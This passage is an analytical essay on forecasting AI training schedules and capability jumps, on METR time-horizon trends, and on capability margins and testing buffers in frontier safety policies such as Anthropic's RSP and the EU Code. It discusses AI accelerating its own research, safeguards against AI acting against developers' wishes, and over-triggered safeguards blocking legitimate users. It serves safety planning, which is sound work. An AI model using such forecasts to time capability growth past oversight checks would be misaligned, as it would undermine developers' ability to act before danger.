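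Two delays in 2025 had different causes. The *Financial Times* reported in August that DeepSeek had put off its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. A manager could have planned for that, since new chips often cause trouble and the alternative was already on the market. In May, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta was postponing Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. It was unclear whether the model would ever be good enough, and more computing time might not have helped. A manager who makes a three-point estimate assumes that the task has an end. That is true of training on 30 trillion text fragments, but may not be true of making a model clearly better than the last one. The later discussion of gates covers delays for safety, which are different again.

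### Does the last run resemble the next?

Reference-class forecasting works for a new training run only if earlier runs are similar enough. This is doubtful for whole programmes, because the next run is usually the developer's largest yet and often uses new chips and training methods. Earlier runs are a much better guide when a developer repeats something it has already done. In the GPT-4.5 video, OpenAI's staff thought five to ten people could now retrain a model as good as GPT-4, although GPT-4.5 had needed hundreds. But by the time a developer has enough experience to estimate a model's training time and cost accurately, that model is usually no longer at the frontier.

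There is a good argument for using past projects anyway. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in the tail of cost overruns between small and large projects, between different types of project, or between the US government and private firms. If the tail is that stable, a developer might use the one from ordinary IT projects even though the work is different. This is a reasonable way to check a plan with no room for serious delay, but a weaker source of precise numbers, because the median project in that sample had a budget of only $700,000 and none depended on whether a new training method would work.

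A company's own record is more relevant, but short. If the next run is no different in kind from the last n, the chance that it will overrun by more than any of them is

1 / (n + 1)

With five past runs, the next run has about a 17% chance of overrunning by more than the worst of them. A developer needs nine past runs to reduce that chance to 10%, and by then the earliest will have used outdated chips and methods. Outsiders have even less to go on, because companies rarely publish their original target dates.

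Developers have more history with smaller tasks. A developer may have trained only a few frontier models, but it has run thousands of experiments, fixed many clusters and written many data pipelines. It can record how long each type of task took compared with its estimate, and use that record to estimate the next one. Jørgensen recommends this for software generally, setting minimum and maximum values from past estimation errors instead of experts' feelings. Keeping the data takes little effort, but most of the projects that Jørgensen and colleagues examined hadn't done so.

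### When AI writes the code

Even a good record becomes less useful if the work speeds up. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, up from a few percent before early 2025, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that such figures make AI look helpful but don't amount to "a great leap". The figures are hard to use for estimating because they measure code rather than time. A company that ships eight times as much code may be finishing its old tasks sooner, taking on tasks it would once have skipped, or writing longer programs.

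In 2025 the research group METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a controlled trial that timed developers working with and without AI. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. The trial is strong evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up, but weak evidence about the effect of today's tools, which are far more capable.

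METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested a speed-up instead. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although both results were compatible with no speed-up. METR thought the true effect was probably larger, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were likely to be the tasks where it helped most. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them for comparison.

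Faster coding shortens the whole programme by a smaller proportion than it shortens the coding. Suppose an earlier programme took ten months, with three spent writing code, three running the chips, and four debugging, testing and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding five times faster, those three months become 0.6 and the programme takes 7.6 months, a saving of 24%. Even instant coding would save only 30%. In the model of research progress that Tadepalli uses, progress also speeds up by less than labour increases. If eight times as much code really meant eight times as much useful research labour, and computation stayed the same, progress would be 8^0.55, or about 3.1, times as fast.

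Estimates can also become less precise, relative to the total, as the work gets faster. Suppose most of the uncertainty in the ten-month programme was in debugging and testing, and came to three months either way, or 30% of the total. If the speed-up leaves those three months unchanged, they become 39% of the new 7.6-month total. AI may also speed up debugging, and may already be doing so at the leading companies. In that case the developer has to correct its old records by a factor that nobody has measured well and that changes with each new model. Recent tasks then deserve much more weight than old ones, even though this leaves less data to learn from.

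### Which dates are worth promising

Schedule methods carry over best to work with a clear end that the developer has done many times. Once a pretraining run is going smoothly, the developer can estimate the remaining time mostly from arithmetic and a failure rate, realistically to within a few days either way. The run's cost is also easier to limit than a typical IT project's. The developer knows what the chips cost per hour, saves copies of the model along the way, and can stop at a fixed budget with a working model, though perhaps a worse one than it wanted.

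Preparing new hardware or building a new training system is closer to difficult software work. Reference classes still help if the developer keeps records of individual tasks, but estimates should have wide ranges, and the plan should allow for a single fault delaying everything. The team should make a new estimate whenever a round of fixes fails, instead of assuming it is nearly finished.

Kuhn advises researchers to admit that it is often hard to plan more than a couple of weeks ahead, and to make later milestones vaguer or drop them. He suggests giving dates as 90% ranges and separately stating the chance that a technique will work, such as 75%. If a team says that an experiment will end in three to five weeks and has a 75% chance of success, a manager can plan for both outcomes. A team that gives only a launch date for the finished model has to assume that the experiment will succeed.

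## Forecasting capabilities: can a jump be seen in advance?

A training run can finish on schedule and still produce a model its developer did not plan for. To prepare, the developer has to forecast what the model will be able to do, and it can try to forecast three things. The first is the model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text. The second is its score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks such as 500 maths problems. The third is its real-world ability, meaning what people will be able to do with it, such as whether an untrained criminal could use it to break into a hospital's computers. Developers can forecast loss well and benchmark scores sometimes, but they forecast real-world ability badly, even though the danger depends on it.

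### Scaling laws and loss

A *scaling law* is a formula relating a model's loss to the resources used to train it. A typical example is the curve that Microsoft AI fitted to its family of small models, L = A·C^(−α) + E, where C is the amount of computation and E is the loss that more computation cannot remove. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the avoidable loss, and a hundred times as much removes about 21%. A developer can fit the curve to cheap runs and predict the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss this way, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

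Loss is predictable largely because it is an average over an enormous number of guesses about the next piece of text. This averaging also hides the changes that a safety team most wants to know about. For example, a model that has just learned to write working attack code does better on only a tiny share of those guesses, so its loss barely changes.

These forecasts also have a limited range. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's loss on one set of texts to predict loss on another, at up to about twenty times the computation. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that only larger experiments can show that a pattern found in small runs will continue. For a frontier developer, the larger experiment is often the next model.

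### How steady progress becomes sudden success

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get every one right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. The chance of completing the task is

(success rate per step)^20

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 97% per step it succeeds 54% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. The failure rate per step falls steadily, from 10% to 3% to 1%, or by roughly two thirds each time. But someone who tests only the whole task sees the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

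Earlier progress is even harder to see. When a model's success rate on each step improves from 60% to 80%, its success rate on the whole task rises from almost zero to about 1%. A test of 20 attempts would probably show no successes at either level.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure and disappear when the researcher scores something continuous, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer. This is good advice for the 20-step task, because a tester who records each step can foresee the rise long before the model completes a whole task.

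The jump is still real, though. A hospital loses its records when an attacker completes the break-in, and an attack that fails at step 17 may do no damage. The hospital's risk therefore depends on the chance of completing the whole attack, which is the 12%, 54% and 82%. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* about measures that are all-or-nothing by nature. They also found sudden improvement on two standard benchmarks with a continuous measure, so the choice of measure can't explain every case.

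A model becomes dangerous sooner if an attacker can try repeatedly. The arithmetic is the same as for a company's parallel trials, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model's repeated attempts at a problem. A model that is 90% reliable per step completes the 20-step task 12% of the time, but in ten independent attempts it will succeed at least once about 73% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰). That is good enough for an attacker who can fail nine times without alerting anyone.

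### What counts as a jump

Whether a result counts as a capability jump depends on what the developer planned for. The simplest test is whether the result falls well outside a range the developer wrote down before training. If a company gave a 90% range of 10 to 20 on an ability scale and the model reaches 40, that is a jump, even if the curve behind it looks smooth. Without a written range, staff can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they had predicted the result.

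If ability on some scale doubles every d months, the size of a surprise also shows how early it came:

months early = d × log₂(actual level ÷ forecast level)

If capability doubles every four months, a model at twice the forecast level is four months early. The developer can compare those four months directly with the time it needs to prepare safeguards.

A high score on one benchmark may be a quirk of that benchmark, so it also helps to check whether the gain holds up on whole tasks that people care about. Breaking the task into steps instead tests whether the developer could have forecast the gain. If it could have, the next forecast should improve, but the model is just as dangerous.

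### Forecasting when an ability will appear

It is especially hard to forecast an ability that current models lack completely, because a row of zeros has no slope to extend. Snell and colleagues found a partial solution. They took small open models at various stages of pretraining and *fine-tuned* them, meaning that they trained them briefly on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat random guessing at an earlier stage than the others did, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The researchers described the shift with

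E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a forecast for models without fine-tuning. They tried this on four benchmarks whose results they already knew, and in the best cases the forecast reached models with four times the computation.

Epoch AI reports that the computation used for frontier training grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about ten months. The warning is shorter if algorithms also improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year, though the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Effective compute* is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that models from different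 years can be compared. With the central estimate, it grows thirtyfold a year, and a fourfold increase takes only about five months.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for warnings within a single training run. Howe trained 30 very small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on an artificial language. They differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training. Howe studied copying, the ability to predict that a sequence that has begun to repeat will continue as before. This ability appeared abruptly, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Before that, one part of the network had learned to look back at the preceding word, a known building block of copying. Copying appeared a median of 975 steps (about 15% of training) after this signal crossed a set level. The loss curve ranked the runs equally well but gave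 only 50 steps of warning.

Howe then tested the rule blind, fixing all its numbers before training new models. For each model, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which copying would appear. Copying appeared inside the window in all ten models with a new configuration, and in nine out of ten trained on a different artificial language. The fixed delay of 975 steps failed when Howe changed the speed of learning. However, a proportional rule, which predicts copying at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appears, passed another blind test on all five models.

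To count false alarms, Howe built models that were blocked from ever learning to copy. The signal gave no false alarms in these models until Howe designed a language in which looking at the preceding word was useful for reasons other than copying. It then gave a false alarm in all ten blocked models. Combining the signal with a measure of partial copying removed the false alarms.

This is strong evidence that a measurable warning precedes some sudden abilities, but it covers only one simple ability in tiny models, and Howe makes no claim about frontier models. Nobody knows the building blocks of most dangerous abilities, and a company that trains one frontier model at a time can't calibrate a rule on 30 copies of it. Even if the same 15% held in a 90-day pretraining run, the developer would get about two weeks' notice, which is enough time to pause the run but not to build safeguards that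 take nine months.

Chance also limits forecasts made before a run starts. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten versions of each of several small models, with the versions again differing only in their random seeds. The same ability emerged at different points in training, although larger models acquired it earlier on average. A developer that trains one large model sees only one of the possible timings, and chance helps determine which one.

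### Forecasting scores from earlier models

A developer can also use other models' scores to forecast capabilities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how well the computation used in pretraining predicts the best score that a model can reach after further training. They used about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly tested ones on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the models from one period, set so that 98% of models should fall below it, and checked it against models from the next period. On four benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult maths problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

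An error of two points matters because it allows the share of models above the curve to double from 2% to 4%, and an unexpectedly able model would be one of those. The researchers also tested their curves only within the range of computation that earlier models had covered, and a frontier run usually goes beyond it. A forecast based on scale alone can fail badly. In maths, the estimated attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data, as training methods improved.

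Ho and colleagues took a different approach, placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. In their formula,

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the benchmarks, a hard new test can continue the measurement once models reach top scores on an easy old one. The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

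Researchers can use a long record like this to check how well a simple forecast would have done. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. They deliberately chose a date that would be hard to forecast from, just before the first reasoning models came out. Looking back, they also found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

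Such a change is harder to notice while it is happening. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations where none occurred. If one review in ten took place during a real acceleration, and the method caught every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. An alarm would therefore justify a closer look, but it would be too unreliable to halt a training programme automatically.

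### Time horizons

The best-known trend in AI ability comes from METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

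where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The horizon is the t at which p is 50%, which is 2^(a/b). GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes later that year, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time at 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but at 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161) since 2023.

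In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table below shows what the earlier trends would have predicted, starting from GPT-5. It gives two dates because OpenAI announced Astra's cyber abilities in September and METR's update came out in November.

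| Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (March 2025 estimate) | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 131 days (January 2026 estimate) | 19 hours | 26 hours |
| 107 days (fast end of the January range) | 30 hours | 44 hours |

If a work week is 40 hours, the latest models are above the central trend and near or beyond the fast end of its range. A developer relying on the January 2026 estimate would have expected Astra to arrive three to five months later than it did, and one still relying on the March 2025 estimate would have expected it to arrive more than a year later than it did. Both estimates correctly predicted exponential growth, but a modest error in the doubling time causes a large error in the predicted date.

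Another forecast, from early 2026, hasn't come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means growth of about tenfold a year. The slowdown may still come in 2027, but a company that had counted on it in 2026 would have had less time than it expected.

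These comparisons are rough because METR changed its tasks between measurements. By January, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November tasks extend the range, but their human completion times are partly estimates. The usual error bands don't cover this problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the same trend forward, notes that its bands reflect differences between the selected models and leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

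The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's earlier set of 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A jump on the chart may reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty barely changes. Nobody yet knows whether there is another such range between a week and a month.

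### Forecasting effects in the world

METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which makes them cleaner than most real work. The November update added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A forecaster who knows only that a model can do a week of checkable programming can't tell how well it would choose a research project.

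In AI research, METR has tried to measure the real-world effect directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. Part of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. They had warned that AI's own contribution to research might make their straight-line forecast too low, and this apparently happened at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

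The finding surprised professional forecasters. In 2025, the AI Futures Project had published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. In August 2026, the group's most bullish member gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human research teams before 2029. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected AI to reach that milestone in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also admits underestimating both how good AI already was at research and how fast it was improving. These experts follow the field full time, so a company shouldn't assume its own managers will do much better.

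For dangerous uses, there is a proposal but no record to score. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want developers to measure *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it:

uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

If 5% of novices complete a safe stand-in task on their own and 25% do so with the model, the uplift is fivefold. Such studies can take months, and at the current pace horizons double in under four months. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest estimating uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier human studies. They would run new studies only as spot checks or when the estimate is worrying. This would be quick, but the formula is most likely to fail when a new model differs from those in the earlier studies, which is also when a jump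 is most likely.

### Whether the uncertainty shrinks

In software, the cone of uncertainty is supposed to narrow as a project goes on. Uncertainty about a model's final loss narrows in roughly the same way during training. The developer can compare the run with the predicted curve every day, and the final loss can change less as the remaining training shrinks.

Developers can predict some test scores earlier in training than others. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models already score close to the best that later training achieves on a benchmark of general knowledge, but far below it on difficult maths and following instructions. At the end of pretraining, a developer may therefore be able to judge its model's knowledge fairly well but still have little idea how well it will reason or act, and that uncertainty lasts into reinforcement learning.

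Testing narrows the range of estimates of a model's capability only if the test includes tasks the model fails. If the model completes nearly every task, the results set only a lower bound on what it can do. METR had this problem in 2026, when its measurements were least precise for the most capable models.

Rare successes cause a similar problem. If a model fails a dangerous task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Kazdan and colleagues improve such estimates by pooling results across many problems and testing the hardest ones most. But their method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

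Uncertainty can grow after release. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, and it depends on the prompts, tools and computing time they have. Users may later find better prompts, connect new tools or use more computing time on each attempt. An estimate of the model's abilities that was accurate on release day may be too low six months later, even though the model hasn't changed.

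## Reserves: spare time against distance from a dangerous capability

An AI developer that can't forecast its models' abilities accurately needs some protection against being wrong. Software managers have the same problem with dates, so they keep time or money in reserve. *Contingency* is the reserve they add to an estimate to cover risks the team has identified, such as a supplier who often delivers late. The schedule buffer consists of contingency and a reserve for problems nobody listed.

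### Why a shared buffer can be smaller

In the payroll project, each of nine tasks took 7 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 weeks. To be 95% sure of finishing any one task on time, the manager has to add about 2.7 weeks to it. Doing this for all nine adds 25 weeks to the project.

Most of that time would go to waste, because the nine tasks are unlikely to run late together. If their delays are independent, a single buffer of about 8 weeks at the end gives the whole project a 95% chance of finishing on time. The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt popularised this kind of shared buffer in his 1997 book *Critical Chain*. Its size is

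buffer = 1.645 × s × √(n + n(n − 1)r)

where s is the standard deviation of one task, n is the number of tasks, and r is the correlation between their delays. With r at 0 the buffer is 8 weeks. With r at 0.3, perhaps because the same few people work on several tasks, it is 15 weeks. With r at 1, every task runs late whenever one does, and the manager needs the full 25 weeks again.

An AI developer can use a shared buffer in the same way for late chips, slow data work and debugging. The buffer must be larger than the formula gives if a single fault can stop everything, or if overruns have the fat tail that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in IT projects. These difficulties are also common in software planning.

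A schedule buffer does little about a dangerous ability that arrives early. Suppose a company promises a model for December, expects to finish it in October, and discovers in June that the unfinished model can already break into well-protected computers. The buffer gives the company two more months before customers expect the model, but the model already exists, so staff may be using it and thieves may be trying to steal it. The company needed a different kind of reserve, either safeguards built in advance or a *capability margin*, which is the distance between the level of ability at which the company acts and the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

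### When to start building safeguards

Suppose a company needs 9 months to build and test its safeguards against cyber misuse. It forecasts that its models will cross the threshold in month 12, and its forecasts of this kind have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 months. If it starts work now, in month 0, the safeguards will be ready in month 9. On a project chart this looks comfortable, with three months to spare. The chance that the threshold comes first is

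Φ((9 − 12) / 4) = Φ(−0.75) ≈ 23%

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value.

To cut the chance to 5%, the company must have the safeguards ready 1.645 standard deviations before the forecast date:

12 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ month 5.4

The work takes 9 months, so it should have started about 3.6 months ago. For a 1% chance, it should have started more than six months ago.

The answer depends heavily on how good the company's estimates are:

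| Assumptions | Chance of crossing unprotected if work starts now | How much sooner to start for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 23% | 3.6 months |
| Forecast error of 2 months | 7% | 0.3 months |
| Forecast error of 8 months | 35% | 10.2 months |
| Safeguards take 30% longer than planned | 47% | 6.3 months |

The last row uses the average overrun that Jørgensen found for software projects. Safeguards are partly software, so a company that plans carefully for an early threshold can still fail because its engineers finish late. An error of 4 months isn't pessimistic either, because METR's January 2026 trend predicted a model like Astra three to five months later than one arrived.

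A company that discovers in month 0 that it should have started earlier can look for simpler safeguards that take only 5.4 months, or postpone the training that it expects to take its models over the threshold. A delay of 3.6 months moves the forecast to month 15.6 and brings the risk back down to 5%. Software managers can rarely change when their system is needed. A payroll system for a tax change, for example, has to work by the date the change takes effect, however fast the team works. An AI developer partly controls when its safeguards become necessary, although delaying training may mean falling behind its rivals.

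Sharing reserves works less well here than for late tasks. Suppose the company tracks three dangerous capabilities, each with a 23% chance of arriving before its safeguards. If the three were independent, all of them would arrive early only about 1% of the time, and one emergency team could reasonably cover them all. But the same improvement in training often makes a model better at programming, biology and planning at once. If the three always arrived early together, the chance of all three arriving early would be 23%, and the team would face three emergencies in the same month.

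### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

An important advantage of a capability margin over an early start is that the company doesn't have to know when its models will become dangerous. It only has to notice when they are getting close. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

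The buffer had to be larger than the gap between tests. Suppose a model is just below the warning level at one test, at slightly less than a sixth of the dangerous level. By the next test, its effective compute has quadrupled to about two thirds of the dangerous level. It can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before reaching that level, and the testers have to work in that time. If the second test comes 60 days into a training run that uses the same chips throughout, they have about 30 days. That is tight but workable, since Anthropic's later policy aimed to finish testing and reach a decision in about a month.

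The sixfold buffer was therefore meant to give Anthropic time to test, not time to build safeguards. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic committed to pausing training and finding out how dangerous the model was. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to the model's parameters and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That is an ordinary financial reserve, and it carries over fairly easily from other kinds of project.

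The factor of six was much harder to put into practice. In its test for autonomous abilities, for example, Anthropic planned to give a model tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. These rules are cautious, but they don't show that a model that just meets them is a factor of six away from danger. To show that, Anthropic would have to know how the test score rises with effective compute and at what score the danger begins, which requires a kind of capability forecast that developers still make badly.

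In an October 2024 review of how well it had followed the policy, Anthropic admitted that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its staff couldn't confidently predict the buffer's size with the techniques they had, so they relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

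Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that same month, replaced the fixed number with an argument that a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold. Staff had to make this argument after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. They had to assume that a thief or a customer might improve the model in the months after testing, and to forecast informally how it would do at the next round of tests. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could allow less than a fourfold increase before the next test. If staff couldn't make the argument, the company would treat the threshold as crossed.

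This was more honest than keeping a number that nobody could measure, and the last rule is good because it makes uncertainty a reason for more protection. But outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently far". Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the margin was still there, and a company under pressure to release a model would have a reason to prefer the more relaxed reading. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, with changes that affect its gates more than its margins.

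### How long a margin lasts

A margin measured in effective compute shrinks as models improve, so its value in months depends on the pace of progress:

months = 12 × log(margin) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates what a faster pace would mean. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computation and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. If progress doubles, the company makes two normal years of progress in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold, because the yearly gains multiply.

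A sixfold margin lasts about 10 months if growth is 9-fold a year, and about 5 months if it is 81-fold. Figures from Epoch AI and from Ho and colleagues suggest growth of roughly 30-fold a year, at which the margin would last a little over 6 months.

The policy uses this definition to decide when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research, which is one of its capability thresholds. The definition concerns how fast models' capabilities improve. A company doesn't automatically meet it when its researchers become twice as productive, because doubling the work doesn't necessarily double the results. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and said it had been difficult to put into practice. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If that is also true under the policy's definition, any margin the company fixed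 at the old pace now lasts half as long.

The same formula can be turned around to show how large a margin would have to be to leave time for building safeguards. If they take 9 months, the margin must be

9^(9/12) ≈ 5.2 at the normal pace

81^(9/12) = 27 at the doubled pace

These figures assume that the company notices as soon as a model reaches the warning level. If it tests only after every fourfold increase, the model may be up to four times past that level before the company notices, so the margins must be four times as large, or about 21 and 108. A sixfold buffer is far too small at either pace. A company that relies on one must either already have safeguards ready or be willing to stop.

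The calculation also shows why it helps to schedule tests by effective compute as well as by the calendar. If a test is due after every fourfold increase, the interval between tests falls from between seven and eight months at the normal pace to just under four at the doubled pace, even if nobody notices that progress has sped up. With a test every six months, effective compute grows threefold between tests at the normal pace but ninefold at the doubled one. Calendar tests are still necessary because users and engineers can get more out of an existing model without training a new one.

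### What other developers and the EU Code say

Google DeepMind took a similar approach in its first safety framework, from May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with warning tests designed to leave a safety buffer before a model reached a critical level. The company calls the warning level an *alert threshold*. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one kind of cyber ability but not the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, which is how a capability margin is supposed to work.

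Other companies are less specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

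One criterion comes close to measuring capability margins. It covers how a company allows for improvements made after a model is trained, including the size of any safety margin and the reasons for choosing it. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, which means a moderately good answer with important gaps. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 25%, NVIDIA scored 10%, and the other six companies scored zero. Companies did somewhat better on how often they test, though seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Anthropic received full marks for scheduling tests by both effective compute and calendar time, and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

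Stelling and colleagues also looked for something very like the lead-time calculation. They wanted each company to explain why its safeguards against AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes would be ready in time, and to support the explanation with technical milestones and dates based on capability forecasts. No company scored above 25% on this criterion.

These scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less in private than it promises in public. The assessment also used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. Still, it is good evidence that most companies had not publicly committed to a specific margin, so an outsider reading their frameworks couldn't work out how early they would act.

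The European Union has begun to ask for this information. Companies can show they comply with its AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk, which could cause harm on a very large scale. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company has to go through the chapter's risk assessment before major decisions such as releasing a model or significantly updating one.

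The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. It should be appropriate to the risk, but the Code doesn't specify its size.

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. This requirement is valuable because it produces two of the three numbers in the lead-time calculation, the forecast and its error. A regulator who also knew how long the safeguards take to build could calculate the chance that the safeguards would be late. After a few years, the regulator could compare the forecasts with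 what happened and see whose error bars were too narrow.

### The cost of false alarms

The main objection to large margins is that they trigger safeguards for models that turn out to be harmless. With a margin of 27, developers treat a model as a warning even though it has less than 4% of the effective compute of a dangerous one. Safeguards use computing power, slow down releases and sometimes block legitimate users, such as a biologist whose questions about a virus set off an automatic filter.

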